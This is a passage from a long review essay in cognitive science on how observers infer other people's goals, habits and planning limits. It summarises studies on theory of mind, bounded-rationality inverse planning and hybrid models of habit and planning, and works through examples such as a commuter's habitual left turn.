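The proposal that Ullman and Bass consider most likely is that people use a separate system to understand automatic behavior. The observer first judges whether a person is acting automatically or reflectively, and applies theory of mind only if the person seems reflective. Otherwise, the observer reasons about the person more as they would about a machine. Ullman and Bass think this could explain why people describe others as robots or puppets, or say that someone isn't really there.

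They admit that their data can't show which proposal is right, and suggest looking at brain activity. Researchers could find the regions that respond when a person thinks about other minds, then check how strongly those regions respond to someone who seems scripted. If observers use a separate system for such people, the response should be weaker. If observers rely on their own scripts, regions involved in their own automatic actions should respond instead.

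A reviewer of Ullman and Bass's paper objected that a barista who asks about milk may be following a script and still intend to do her job well. They reply that this adds mental states the explanation doesn't need. They also argue that even if she has such an intention, the customer probably never thinks about it.

The second part of the reply is convincing for a customer who is just ordering coffee. The appeal to economy is weaker, because a separate system for people who act automatically is a larger addition than an intention. A version of the devaluation test might help show whether the customer attributes an intention to the barista. Suppose they both know that the café has run out of milk. If the customer has been treating her only as a script, he should expect her to keep asking about milk. If he expects her to stop, he has apparently assumed all along that she wants to serve people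 what they order.

### Teachers who repeat themselves

The clips and the survey don't show what makes someone seem automatic. *Teaching Without Thinking* (Bass, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) studied repetition as one possible cue. In its videos, a teacher visits three groups of students and comments on each group's project. Her comments to the three groups are identical, similar or all different, depending on the version. The actors wore masks so that the researchers could use the same footage and change only the sound. Sixty people watched one version each. They rated the teacher most automatic when her comments were identical, less so when they were similar, and least when they were all different.

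Further experiments found that people also thought less of a repetitive teacher. This is a puzzle for standard models of teaching, in which a teacher is as good as the information she gives, since a teacher who isn't thinking may still say something useful. But viewers couldn't see the projects, and a comment given to everyone is less likely to suit any particular group, so they could have marked her down without considering what was going on in her mind. A later experiment is harder to explain this way because it tied people's judgements to whether she hesitated and said "um", which has little to do with how well her advice fits.

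When Bass and colleagues gave viewers a reason for a teacher's repetition, it no longer necessarily made the teacher seem to be acting automatically. Bayes' rule would predict this, since a good reason to repeat oneself makes repetition likely even from someone who is thinking carefully. The result also suggests that observers compare explanations for what they see, as they would when inferring a goal, rather than just reacting to the repetition itself.

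In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) studied this question in children aged 3 to 7. The children saw one teacher give three students identical advice about their drawings and another give each student different advice. The children then said which teacher was not really thinking carefully about the students. Those who did better on tests of theory of mind, such as predicting what someone with a false belief will do, were better at picking the teacher who gave identical advice, even after the researchers controlled for age.

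This counts somewhat against a wholly separate system, because the ability to notice automatic behaviour appears to develop alongside the ability to reason about minds. But the question asked what a teacher was thinking about, so a child might need theory of mind just to understand it. A child could also notice that the teacher isn't thinking about the students and still assume that she wants them to draw well.

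Gershman and colleagues had earlier pointed out that it is hard to say at what age children should begin to understand habits. A habit doesn't depend on the person's current beliefs, so it might be easier to grasp than a false belief. But young children struggle to predict actions that they know to be mistaken, and habitual actions are sometimes mistaken.

### Judging the process behind an action

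A habit and a plan can produce the same action. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, tested whether people care about such a difference when they can see it. They taught participants, most of whom had never programmed, a simple language for steering a robot through a maze. Participants then watched pairs of robots in the same maze, with each robot's program shown, and chose the better program. The programs in each pair differed in only one respect.

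In the first experiment, 96% of choices favoured the program that reached the goal in fewer steps. When both robots moved identically, 89% favoured the shorter program, and 62% favoured the one that could solve more mazes. In a second experiment with many more pairs, the corresponding figures were 88%, 66% and 62%. People therefore judge robots partly by how they decide, even when the robots act identically.

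The preference for programs that could solve more mazes is the finding most relevant to habits, because a habit works only in the circumstances in which it formed. The preference was modest, and there were signs that people may not have been judging programs by how many mazes they could solve. Across the pairs designed to test this, the programs people called better were not reliably the ones that another group thought would solve more mazes. The study shows that people care whether a way of deciding is flexible once they know about it. In everyday life, however, nobody can read the program, so an onlooker at Maya's junction would first have to infer which kind of process was at work.

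In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues propose that people make such inferences using a *principle of rational mental effort*, the expectation that others use mental effort sensibly and think no more than their goals require. As Bass and colleagues describe it, the model covers cases in which someone solving a puzzle is daydreaming or relying on a solution they already know. *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* reports that a model based on the same principle predicted participants' answers when they were asked why an agent had paused while finding its way.

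This theory takes into account the effort of planning, which the naive utility calculus and researchers who study infants usually leave out. It could also explain the door-knob predictions without a separate system for habits. A man who hesitates is probably thinking, and if so, he will remember the warning, whereas a man in a hurry avoids the effort of thinking by doing what usually works. Bass and colleagues object that the model still assumes a person is pursuing goals, while someone acting from habit may not be. But whether the man chose not to think or simply failed to makes little difference to predictions about the door knob.

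The speed of a choice is an ambiguous cue. Bass and colleagues cite research by Gates and others in which a quick choice indicates a strong preference. Someone who hardly pauses before taking an apple probably likes apples much more than oranges. But a commuter who takes the old road without slowing down may love the view or may not be thinking. Observers need other evidence, such as his history, to tell which.

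Observers can also adjust to a person without deciding whether that person acts from habit. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, suggest that people judge efficiency against a baseline for each individual, because everyone has their own way of moving. Observers would then need no special explanation when an acquaintance who always wanders a little does so today. Thornton and Tamir (2021), in *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, found that people's estimates of how likely one everyday action is to follow another were accurate when compared with rates from large records of behaviour. Someone can use this knowledge to predict a routine without any view about what causes it, as with Harold and his food truck.

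### Whether people notice habit too rarely

The clearest evidence that people underrate habit comes from *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022). In one study, 112 American college students explained what made them drink coffee. They said tiredness was about twice as important as habit, according to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, an account from the researchers' university. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. Habit influenced coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

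In the other study, an online experiment, 809 adults recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory and then practised pressing one of two keys. The researchers then asked them to help with some extra trials, and they answered by pressing the key for yes or no. Those who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both keys equally, but participants tended to attribute their answer to their mood. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* also reports that people still attributed behaviour to inner states when they could earn money for accuracy and when they were explaining someone else's behaviour.

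Ullman and Bass reply that in much work of this kind, people explain their own behaviour. They add that a question like "Why did you do that?" prompts people to answer in terms of beliefs and desires, and that people might readily mention scripts if a researcher offered the option, as they did with the door knob. The reply doesn't fit these results very well. The students themselves assigned a weight to habit when they explained their coffee drinking, so they had evidently considered it, and the error persisted when people explained the behaviour of others.

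A better reason for caution is that De Wit and colleagues could not reliably create habits with days of practice, so a preference for a well-practised key may be a weak example of a habit, or may reflect only that the key was easier to press. Another is that, in the coffee study, the students' statements about importance and the statistical influence of habit over a week are on different scales, so a gap between them is hard to interpret exactly.

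Researchers also disagree about how much behaviour is habitual. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. If goals play a part in drinking coffee every morning, students who attribute it to tiredness are less mistaken than they seem. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, attributes part of the difficulty to definitions that specify what causes a habit, because researchers must then establish the cause before they can call a behaviour habitual. He also observes that ordinary people often cite habits when they explain their own behaviour, which seems to conflict with the idea that people overlook habits.

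Gershman and colleagues think that people may attribute habits to others too rarely, but say that their data can't establish this because they measured how often observers expected habit and not how often a person on that route would act from it. They suggest that observers might be biased because planning often takes conscious attention, so people notice their own planning but not their habits. Someone who judges others by that experience would overestimate how often they plan.

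The evidence that people have a concept of habit is strong. They use it to explain a missed shortcut, they excuse a man who jammed a door out of habit, and they expect more habitual behaviour from someone who is rushed or distracted. The evidence that they use it too little is more limited and varies with the kind of action. People seem ready to expect automatic behaviour at a door or a shop counter, where they have often seen it, but reluctant to expect it on a journey. So an onlooker who sees Maya turn left will quite likely think of an errand first, and of habit only when told that she had no business at the old office. Even participants whom Gershman and colleagues had reminded about habits gave Bob roughly an even chance of taking the shortcut after 100 days on the old road. To find out whether they were too optimistic, someone would have to open a shortcut for real commuters who know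 about it and count how many drive past.

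## Planners with limited or faulty computation

A woman goes out to post a letter, pulls the front door shut and realises that her keys are on the kitchen table. Anyone watching can tell that she wants to get back in and didn't mean to lock herself out. The softmax model explains her mistake poorly because it assumes that she had worked out the consequences of every action. Under that assumption, shutting the door could only be a random error, and a very unlikely one because the outcome was so bad for her. A more natural explanation is that she planned only as far as the postbox.

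Several models keep inverse planning but give the agent a planner that stops early, confuses its goals or overlooks part of the situation. These are models of bounded rationality, or decision-making under limits of time, memory and computation. Such limits explain many mistakes, but it is less clear that they explain habit. The devaluation test can check this by showing whether a simulated rat keeps pressing the lever after the food loses its value.

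### Planning a few steps at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, designed an agent that alternates between planning and acting. At every moment it follows the same procedure:

1. The agent checks whether its plan covers the situation it is in. If so, it takes the next action in the plan without any further thought.
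2. If the plan has run out, or something unforeseen has happened, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops.
3. It explores possible sequences of actions from where it stands, usually continuing from whichever situation looks most promising.
4. When it reaches the goal in its search or exhausts the budget, it adds the path to the last situation it explored to its plan, and starts acting again.

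The exploration in step 3 is a partly random version of A* search, a standard method for finding short routes. The agent is more likely to continue from a situation s if the total cost looks low:

P(continue from s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and h(s, g) is a rough guess at the cost of getting from s to the goal g. In a maze, the guess might be the number of squares to the goal, ignoring walls and locked doors. γ controls how random the search is. At 0.1, the usual value in the experiments, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to continue from a situation that looks one step better than another. Its plans therefore vary mainly because its budget varies. The budget averages 38 situations.

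The agent can fail because it relies on a rough guess. If it stops searching early, its plan may end at a square that is close to the goal but on the wrong side of a locked door. It then carries out the plan exactly, so one bad plan produces a series of connected mistakes, whereas errors under the softmax model are independent of each other.

### The goal behind a failed attempt

An observer of such an agent has to infer its plan as well as its goal. Considering every possible plan for every goal would take far too long, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, tracks a sample of them with a *particle filter*. Each particle is a guess at the agent's goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, particles that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it. If a particle's plan runs out, the observer extends it using the agent's own planning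 procedure. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. In harder cases the observer also tries new goals, or new plans from the point where an old one went wrong, so that it can recover a guess it dropped too early.

One of the researchers' mazes contains a red, a yellow and a blue gem, and several locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze. It then uses its key on the first door on the way to the blue gem and gets stuck, because it needed the other two keys.

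Suppose the observer follows ten particles for each gem. Four of the blue gem's particles have plans that fetch the bottom two keys, because their searches went far enough to show that the agent needs them. The other six have plans that go straight to the first door. The particles for the red and yellow gems predict other routes. When the agent turns towards the blue gem's first door, only those six particles have predicted the move. With the settings in the experiments, a prediction that is one square out divides a particle's weight by about 3,000, so almost all the weight goes to the six, and the observer concludes that the agent wants the blue gem. If the agent then gets stuck, that doesn't count against this conclusion, because the six plans lead to the same failure.

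In the actual run, with 30 particles for each gem, the blue gem became the most likely goal when the agent turned towards the door, and remained so after the agent got stuck. A softmax method wrongly favoured the red gem. Its probabilities stopped changing once the agent had used its key, because no action could then lead to any gem and all actions were equally good. Another method, which compares the agent's route with the shortest route to each goal, had already ruled out the red gem. After the failure, however, it gave all three gems the same probability, because it assumes that the agent can still reach its goal.

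### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks: driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting gems, spelling words with lettered blocks and attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each method's most likely goal was correct after three-quarters of a path, and how many states it examined.

| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Softmax | Softmax, told the states in advance |
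|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% (1,429 states) | 92% (10,000) | 86% (2,500) |
| Gems | 3 | 74% (2,099) | 33% (250,000) | 80% (10,000) |
| Blocks | 5 | 91% (2,506) | 56% (250,000) | 96% (10,000) |
| Servers | 20 | 87% (13,321) | 5% (250,000) | 100% (10,000) |

The ordinary softmax method did no better than chance on the gems and servers tasks because even 250,000 states were too few for it to calculate the values of the actions. This failure reflects how much computation the method needs, and not necessarily a flaw in its model of the agent. When the researchers gave it the states the agents would visit, which would be impossible in real use, it was more accurate than the limited planner on all four tasks. Halfway along the path, though, the limited planner was more accurate on every task except the servers. The limited planner's clearest advantage is therefore that it reaches good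 answers early and with little computation.

The imperfect paths in this comparison came from the same kind of planner that Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes, which makes the method's task easier. The method still did fairly well on paths from five people, with 79% correct for the gems and 73% for the blocks.

In a pilot study with eight people, the limited-planner model's inferences about ten paths correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax method. The difference was clearest when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had left behind. People quickly changed their minds about the agent's goal, and the limited-planner model's inferences also shifted quickly. The softmax method treated the backward steps as possible mistakes and continued to favour the old goal.

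A simulated rat with this planner would stop pressing the lever. When the lever came back after the illness, the rat would have no plan left, so it would make a new one for whatever it now wanted. Its thousands of earlier presses would have no effect, since the model keeps no record of them. Maya would also make a new plan each morning. She might overlook a locked gate at the new office, but she wouldn't drive to the old one.

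### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of error to this planner. The agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by trying to spell "paer" when it wants to spell "pear". At each step, there is a small probability that this confusion begins, or ends if it has already begun. The agent may also carry out an action it never planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

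The length of a detour is a clue to the type of mistake. In the researchers' example, someone who takes one step out of the house and goes back for her keys probably moved too soon. If she walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, she probably forgot the keys when she planned the trip.

In one experiment, 20 people watched 16 animations of an agent collecting gems. In another, 32 people each watched ten animations of an agent spelling words. The animations paused at intervals so that participants could choose the agent's most likely goal or goals, and the researchers paid them more for accurate guesses. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks or scored too few points, the researchers analysed the answers of 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second.

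In one gem animation, an agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though it could no longer get through the second. The limited-planner model produced the same inference, but the softmax model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. When an agent stacked letters to spell "paer", people and the limited-planner model both inferred that the goal was "pear", whereas the softmax model assigned a higher probability to "reap" because that word took fewer moves from there.

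The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the word task, higher than any of the simpler models. The researchers chose each model's settings to fit these same judgements, but the full model's advantage held across most of the settings they tried. However, models with only action errors did slightly better than the full model on accidental actions in the gem task. The softmax model also did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans in the word task, perhaps because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them. The experiments therefore support a separate account of planning errors mainly for mistakes that take a long time to undo or can't be undone.

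The researchers also asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in each of the last two animations. Nobody reported a mistake where there was none, and participants noticed 81% of the mistakes with gems and 70% of those with words. But they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal from a mistaken action without knowing what went wrong. An onlooker might realise that Maya wants to get to the new office without knowing whether she turned left through habit, haste or a misread sign.

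People are unlikely to plan these tasks by computing a full softmax policy. A workshop version of *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* reports that eight blocks have 400,000 feasible arrangements, each of which would need a value. The softmax is still common. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from descriptions in words, uses it as a standard way to account for unsystematic errors, and acknowledges that it omits other forms of approximate rationality.

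### When an old plan outlasts a goal

In Alanqary and colleagues' model, an agent whose goal changes continues with its current plan until the plan runs out or something unforeseen happens. An agent that remembers partway through how to spell "pear" may therefore keep stacking letters for "paer" for a few more moves. A rat whose food became worthless in the middle of a plan would likewise finish its planned lever presses.

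The model can explain some everyday slips. Suppose Maya is driving to work and decides to go swimming first. If her current plan already takes her past the turning for the pool, she will miss it. This is close to Dezfouli and Balleine's idea that people run through a sequence without deciding again at each step, but in this model practice has no effect. The length of the plan depends on the search budget, so a driver on her first trip is as likely to miss the turning as one who has made the trip a thousand times. The agent also doesn't keep its plan for the next morning. To behave like Adams's overtrained rats, it would have to store its plans and become more likely to reuse the ones it had used often.

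*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version of this planner, in which the agent stores an estimate of each action's value instead of a fixed sequence of actions. At each step, it improves these estimates with a short search that starts from the old ones. If a reward changed and the search was very short, outdated values could continue to guide the agent for a while, much as they do in the model-free account of habit. However, the agent computes these values for a particular goal while pursuing it, and the model would need an added assumption for the agent to reuse them later, when it has a different goal.

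### Inferring how much someone thinks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a typical range of search budgets. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both what a particular agent or group wants and how much computation it uses.

One example of the problem is an agent that goes to an orange star when it can easily find both an orange and a blue one, and so seems to prefer orange. In another maze, the orange star is just as near but the route to it is harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star. A softmax agent should choose the same way in both mazes because the best routes have the same length. If the agent can look only a few moves ahead, its choices make sense without any change in its preferences. Someone who understood this could help the agent by pointing out the first turn towards the orange star.

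In their model, the probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets b:

P(action | situation) = Σ P(b) × P(action | situation, reward, b)

Trying many budgets would usually be slow, so the researchers use anytime algorithms, which can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. A single run of 20 steps also gives the answer for every smaller budget, so considering all of them takes no longer than considering the largest.

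They first tested the idea on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model predicted 44% of their moves from new positions, compared with 20% for the softmax and 16% for a model that always looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the softmax's β hardly differed between agents. Since the researchers generated the data from their own model, these results show that the method can work but are little evidence about people.

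Their second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is even more purple. The budget here is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other, and a speaker with a budget of zero uses the literal description. Estimating the budget made almost no difference to accuracy. A purely literal model identified the right colour 83.3% of the time, while the models with inferred budgets did so 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped the games by skill and 82.7% when they grouped them by difficulty. The budgets were more informative, since the least successful players fitted a purely literal model and the more successful ones fitted a mixture of literal speech and reasoning about the listener.

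In chess, the model uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and focuses mostly on the promising ones. The budget is the number of positions it examines. The table shows how often each version predicted the human player's move.

| Model | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Imitates human moves, without search | 42.1% |
| Searches 100 positions for every player | 43.6% |
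| Adjusts the balance between familiar and promising moves to the player's rating | 43.8% |
| Adjusts the search budget to the player's rating | 44.2% |

These gains are small, but the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move, which suggests that the budgets measure how much people think.

Jacob and colleagues' maze agents calculate the value of each move from the current rewards, so they would stop pressing a lever once its reward became worthless, however little computation they did. Even an agent that looks only one move ahead would stop heading for a worthless exit. Similarly, a literal speaker ignores the other colours but still describes the one she wants the listener to choose.

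The chess player is different because its search begins from a learned policy, which gives the moves that people usually make in similar positions. With a large budget, the player departs from that policy when the search finds a better move, but with almost no budget it makes the usual move. If two friends agree that the loser gets the prize, a player who thinks ahead will start giving away pieces, while one with no budget will keep making the usual good moves. In this case the model passes the devaluation test for the same reason policy compression does, which is that both combine present values with a tendency towards usual actions.

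Even so, the policy was learned from about 6 million moves by many players, so it represents what people generally do in a position rather than one player's habit, and it doesn't change when one player repeats a move. To model Maya's habits, an observer would need a policy learned from her own journeys. The researchers also never changed the players' aim, so they didn't test whether people with less time keep making their usual moves after such a change. Hardwick's experiment, in which well-practised people pressed the old keys when they had to answer quickly, gives some reason to expect that they would.

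### Observers with limits of their own

The observer in inverse planning also has a lot to compute, because they have to work out what the agent would do under every explanation. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, argue that when a goal can be reached in many ways, people consider only the plans that are easy to predict.

In Nakahashi and Yamada's example, a robot collects three parts to make a key for either a green or an orange door. Each part is available in several places. The robot's path so far isn't the best way to start collecting the orange parts, so an ideal observer concludes that its goal is the green door. But the orange key looks easy to finish from the robot's current position, and people often choose orange, apparently without checking whether the robot could have taken a better path to the orange parts from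 the start. Nakahashi and Yamada model this *plan-predictability bias* by giving more weight to plans with little left to do.

The researchers showed 47 people an agent that had collected some of the parts for an object and asked what it was making. Across nine tasks, the biased model's inferences correlated with people's average ratings at 0.916, compared with 0.765 for full inverse planning. The full model tended to fit people worse when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, as expected if people struggle to compare many possible plans. Some individuals matched the full model better than the biased one, so the limit varies from person to person. The researchers chose paths on which the two models disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary paths.

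This bias changes only the observer's reasoning. The observer still assumes that the agent is pursuing a current goal, and would expect the rat not to press the lever.

*Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) proposes an observer that saves effort by using the simplest adequate model of the other person. To satisfice, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is to settle for something good enough. The observer starts by assuming that the person knows everything relevant, and adds up the surprise of each action, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. When the total passes a threshold, the observer tries the other models on the whole path and keeps the one that fits best. It then raises the threshold by 50% so that it doesn't keep switching models.

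The test used paths that people had actually taken, unlike most research on Bayesian theory of mind. Participants moved a figure through mazes on a screen, and the researchers sometimes hid the walls or the colours of the exits. Using 687 completed paths, the researchers compared the switching observer with a full model that always considered every kind of uncertainty. The switching observer had an average surprise of 34.2 and took 2.6 milliseconds per path, compared with 43.7 and 33.2 milliseconds for the full model. The two predicted almost equally well when the colours of the exits were hidden, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the other conditions. The full model did worse partly because it gave weight to so many possibilities that it rarely made a confident prediction.

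All of these models describe the walker as a softmax planner with current goals, and such a planner would not keep pressing the lever. But a switching observer could easily be given a habit model as an alternative. If the observer first assumes that the commuter only wants to save time, each morning on the old route adds about 3.05 to the total surprise. With Pöppel and Kopp's threshold of 20, the observer would reconsider on the seventh morning and could then switch to the habit model. People may work similarly, but with a much lower threshold, since Gershman and colleagues' participants rarely expected the commuter to ignore the shortcut but often mentioned habit once he had.

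### What a planner leaves out

A planner may also go wrong by overlooking something. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, called a construal. A driver who wants to overtake needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside.

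The model values each construal by how well the driver would really do by planning with it, minus 1 for every object it contains. It then adds a bias for or against noticing particular things, and the driver picks a construal by a softmax over the totals. The bias may come from experience. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota will probably look out for ice more than someone from southern California.

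The observer has to infer these biases from the driving. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 trips each, they recovered the biases about ice and cones well. They recovered the bias about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that most drivers notice them whatever their bias. They later recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten recorded traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

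They also tested whether a standard method could explain an inattentive driver by changing what the driver wants. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a liking for ice, more random error and a different discount rate. The driver it inferred was much more erratic than the real one and sometimes missed the destination. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the method could add only a few kinds of reward and had to assume a particular planner. Under those restrictions, which are common in practice, a driver who overlooks ice can behave differently from one who likes it.

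The same idea offers another explanation of Maya's left turn. Suppose her construal can include or omit the fact that her firm has moved. Reaching her colleagues is worth 10 to her, and reaching the empty building is worth 0. Including the move has a total value of 10 − 1 = 9, so without bias she will almost certainly remember it. If six years of commuting have given her a bias of −10 against thinking about where the office is, the total falls to −1. She then remembers the move only 27% of the time, and on other mornings she plans a good route to the empty building.

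She would therefore keep making the old journey after it had lost its value, as the overtrained rats kept pressing the lever, but she would still be planning, just without taking the move into account. The model also predicts that she will make fewer mistakes when more depends on the journey, whereas a pure habit would not weaken. If an important meeting raised the value of reaching her colleagues to 15, for example, she would remember the move 98% of the time.

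This calculation is circular, because whether Maya remembers the move depends on how useful it would be to remember it, which she could work out only by remembering it. The model makes more sense as a description of what well-adjusted attention would achieve than as a series of steps in her head. Banerjee and colleagues applied it to physical objects such as cars and ice, and all their drivers were simulated, so extending it to a forgotten fact is untested. They also assumed that the observer already knows the driver's rewards, and they didn't model how experience creates a bias. An observer using the model for Maya would still have to explain how six years of left turns made her stop thinking about where the office is.

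## Models that combine planning with habit

One way to give Maya's six years of commuting a direct role is to assume that planning and values learned from experience both influence every choice she makes. Psychologists have fitted models of this kind to people's choices for more than a decade, but in those experiments the researchers knew what the participants wanted, which an onlooker usually doesn't.

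### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which planning and stored values often lead to different choices, so researchers can infer which of the two people rely on.

Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round they chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, and each option paid out money with a probability that drifted slowly between 25% and 75%.

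The most informative rounds are the ones where someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. Someone relying on stored values is then more likely to choose A again, because A led to a reward. A planner is more likely to switch to B, because the blue screen now looks better and B is the more reliable way to reach it.

People's choices showed both patterns. Winning generally made them repeat their first choice, as expected if they relied on stored values, but the effect also depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare path, as expected if they planned. Fourteen of the 17 people clearly showed the effect of winning, and ten showed the effect of the path. People also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not they had won.

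### The hybrid formula

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write the value of a first choice as a weighted average:

Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_stored(a)

To get the planned value, the person multiplies the chance of reaching each screen by the value of the best option there, and adds the results. The stored value reflects how well the same choice has turned out before. When w is 1 the person only plans, and when w is 0 they use only stored values. Daw and colleagues' model also includes the tendency to repeat:

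P(a) ∝ exp(β [Q(a) + p × rep(a)])

Here rep(a) is 1 if the person chose a in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so p measures how much they favour repetition for its own sake.

Suppose the best pink option pays 40% of the time and the best blue option 60%. The planned values are then 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B. A person has just chosen A and won, and their stored values are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. Daw and colleagues' median estimates were 0.39 for w, 5.19 for β at the first choice and 0.11 for p. With these estimates, the person chooses A again with probability 0.67, whereas a pure planner with the same β would choose A with probability 0.40.

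The hybrid model explained the choices better than planning or stored values alone, even after the researchers allowed for its extra parameters. For the middle half of the participants, w was between 0.29 and 0.59, so most people used both planning and stored values.

The 61% weight on stored values doesn't mean that habit controls 61% of behaviour. The payoffs kept changing, which should encourage planning. Daw and colleagues also found no significant shift towards habit during the session, and because the weight didn't grow with practice, it is a doubtful measure of a six-year habit.

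The participants also had little reason to plan. Kool and colleagues simulated the task with many combinations of settings and found that planning hardly increased the winnings. They then designed a version in which planning increased them more, partly by making each first choice always lead to the same place. About 200 people played each version online, and those who played the new one relied more on planning. This suggests that w depends partly on how much a person would gain by planning, so an observer might expect Maya to plan more when a wrong turn would make her miss something important.

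The brain scans complicate the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had associated with stored values, also reflected values computed by planning, more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the stored values. A habit could then reflect past planning as well as past rewards.

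### Inferring the goal and the habit together

Daw and colleagues inferred w from people's choices, knowing that everyone wanted money. An onlooker would have to infer the goal g as well:

P(g, w | action, history) ∝ P(action | g, w, history) × P(g) × P(w | history, speed, load)

"Load" means how much else the person has on their mind. History appears twice because it determines the stored values and also affects how much weight they are likely to have. The current goal changes only the planned values, since the stored ones reflect what was rewarding before.

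We can apply this to Maya's left turn. As before, the observer starts with a 10% chance that she is running an errand at the old office and a 90% chance that she is going to work at the new one. Reaching her intended building is worth 10, and reaching the other is worth 0. With β set to 0.29, a pure planner turns the wrong way 5% of the time. Her stored values are 10 for left and 0 for right. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose w is either 1, which is pure planning, or 0.2, which is mostly habit.

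If Maya has an errand at the old office, she turns left with probability 0.95 at either value of w, because planning and habit both lead her that way. If she is going to work, the probability of a left turn is 0.05 when she plans and 0.85 when she acts mostly on habit. The table shows how the observer's conclusions depend on how likely the observer thought habit was beforehand.

| Chance of habit before the turn | Chance of an errand after it | Chance of habit after it |
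|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0% |
| 5% | 54% | 25% |
| 20% | 33% | 61% |
| 50% | 19% | 86% |
| 80% | 13% | 96% |

An observer who ignores habit gets the same 68% as in the original calculation. An observer who considers habit and planning equally likely ends up at 19%, not far above the initial 10%, because a habitual turn is weak evidence of today's goal. A right turn would be more informative about how she chooses. It would lower the probability that she is acting out of habit from 50% to 14%, since someone acting on six years of left turns would seldom turn right.

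The prior probability that Maya is acting from habit should depend on what the observer knows about her and about this particular morning. People who predicted which way a man would turn a door knob considered his experience at home, his haste and his distraction, so it is reasonable to include these factors. McLaurin and colleagues found that automaticity varied more between moments in one person's week than between people, so w should be able to change from one morning to the next, although Daw and colleagues kept w constant for each person.

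Speed is harder to include because it is ambiguous for Maya, as it was for the commuter. A model that used a fast turn only to adjust w would leave out the possibility that she strongly wants something at the old office.

Gershman and colleagues did not build this joint model. The only equation they fitted to people's predictions was a curve:

y = a / (1 + exp(−bx − c))

Here y is the average predicted probability that Bob keeps to his old route, x is the number of days he has commuted, and a, b and c are fitted to the answers. The curve summarises how expectations rise and level off. It includes no goals, planner or stored values, so it can't be used to predict what someone would conclude about Bob's desires after seeing him ignore the shortcut.

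Good evidence therefore supports the hybrid as a model of how people choose in the two-step task, but the calculation for Maya only illustrates how an observer could use it. Researchers could test whether observers do use it by giving people an agent's history and one new action, then asking what the agent's goal was and whether the agent acted from habit. They would also need a rule for how habits carry over between places. Gershman and colleagues point out that the man in their example had only just started his job, so he had hardly had time to form a habit at the office door. A model of people's predictions must therefore let the values he stored for doors at home affect what he is expected to do at the office door.

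### People who are consistent in their mistakes

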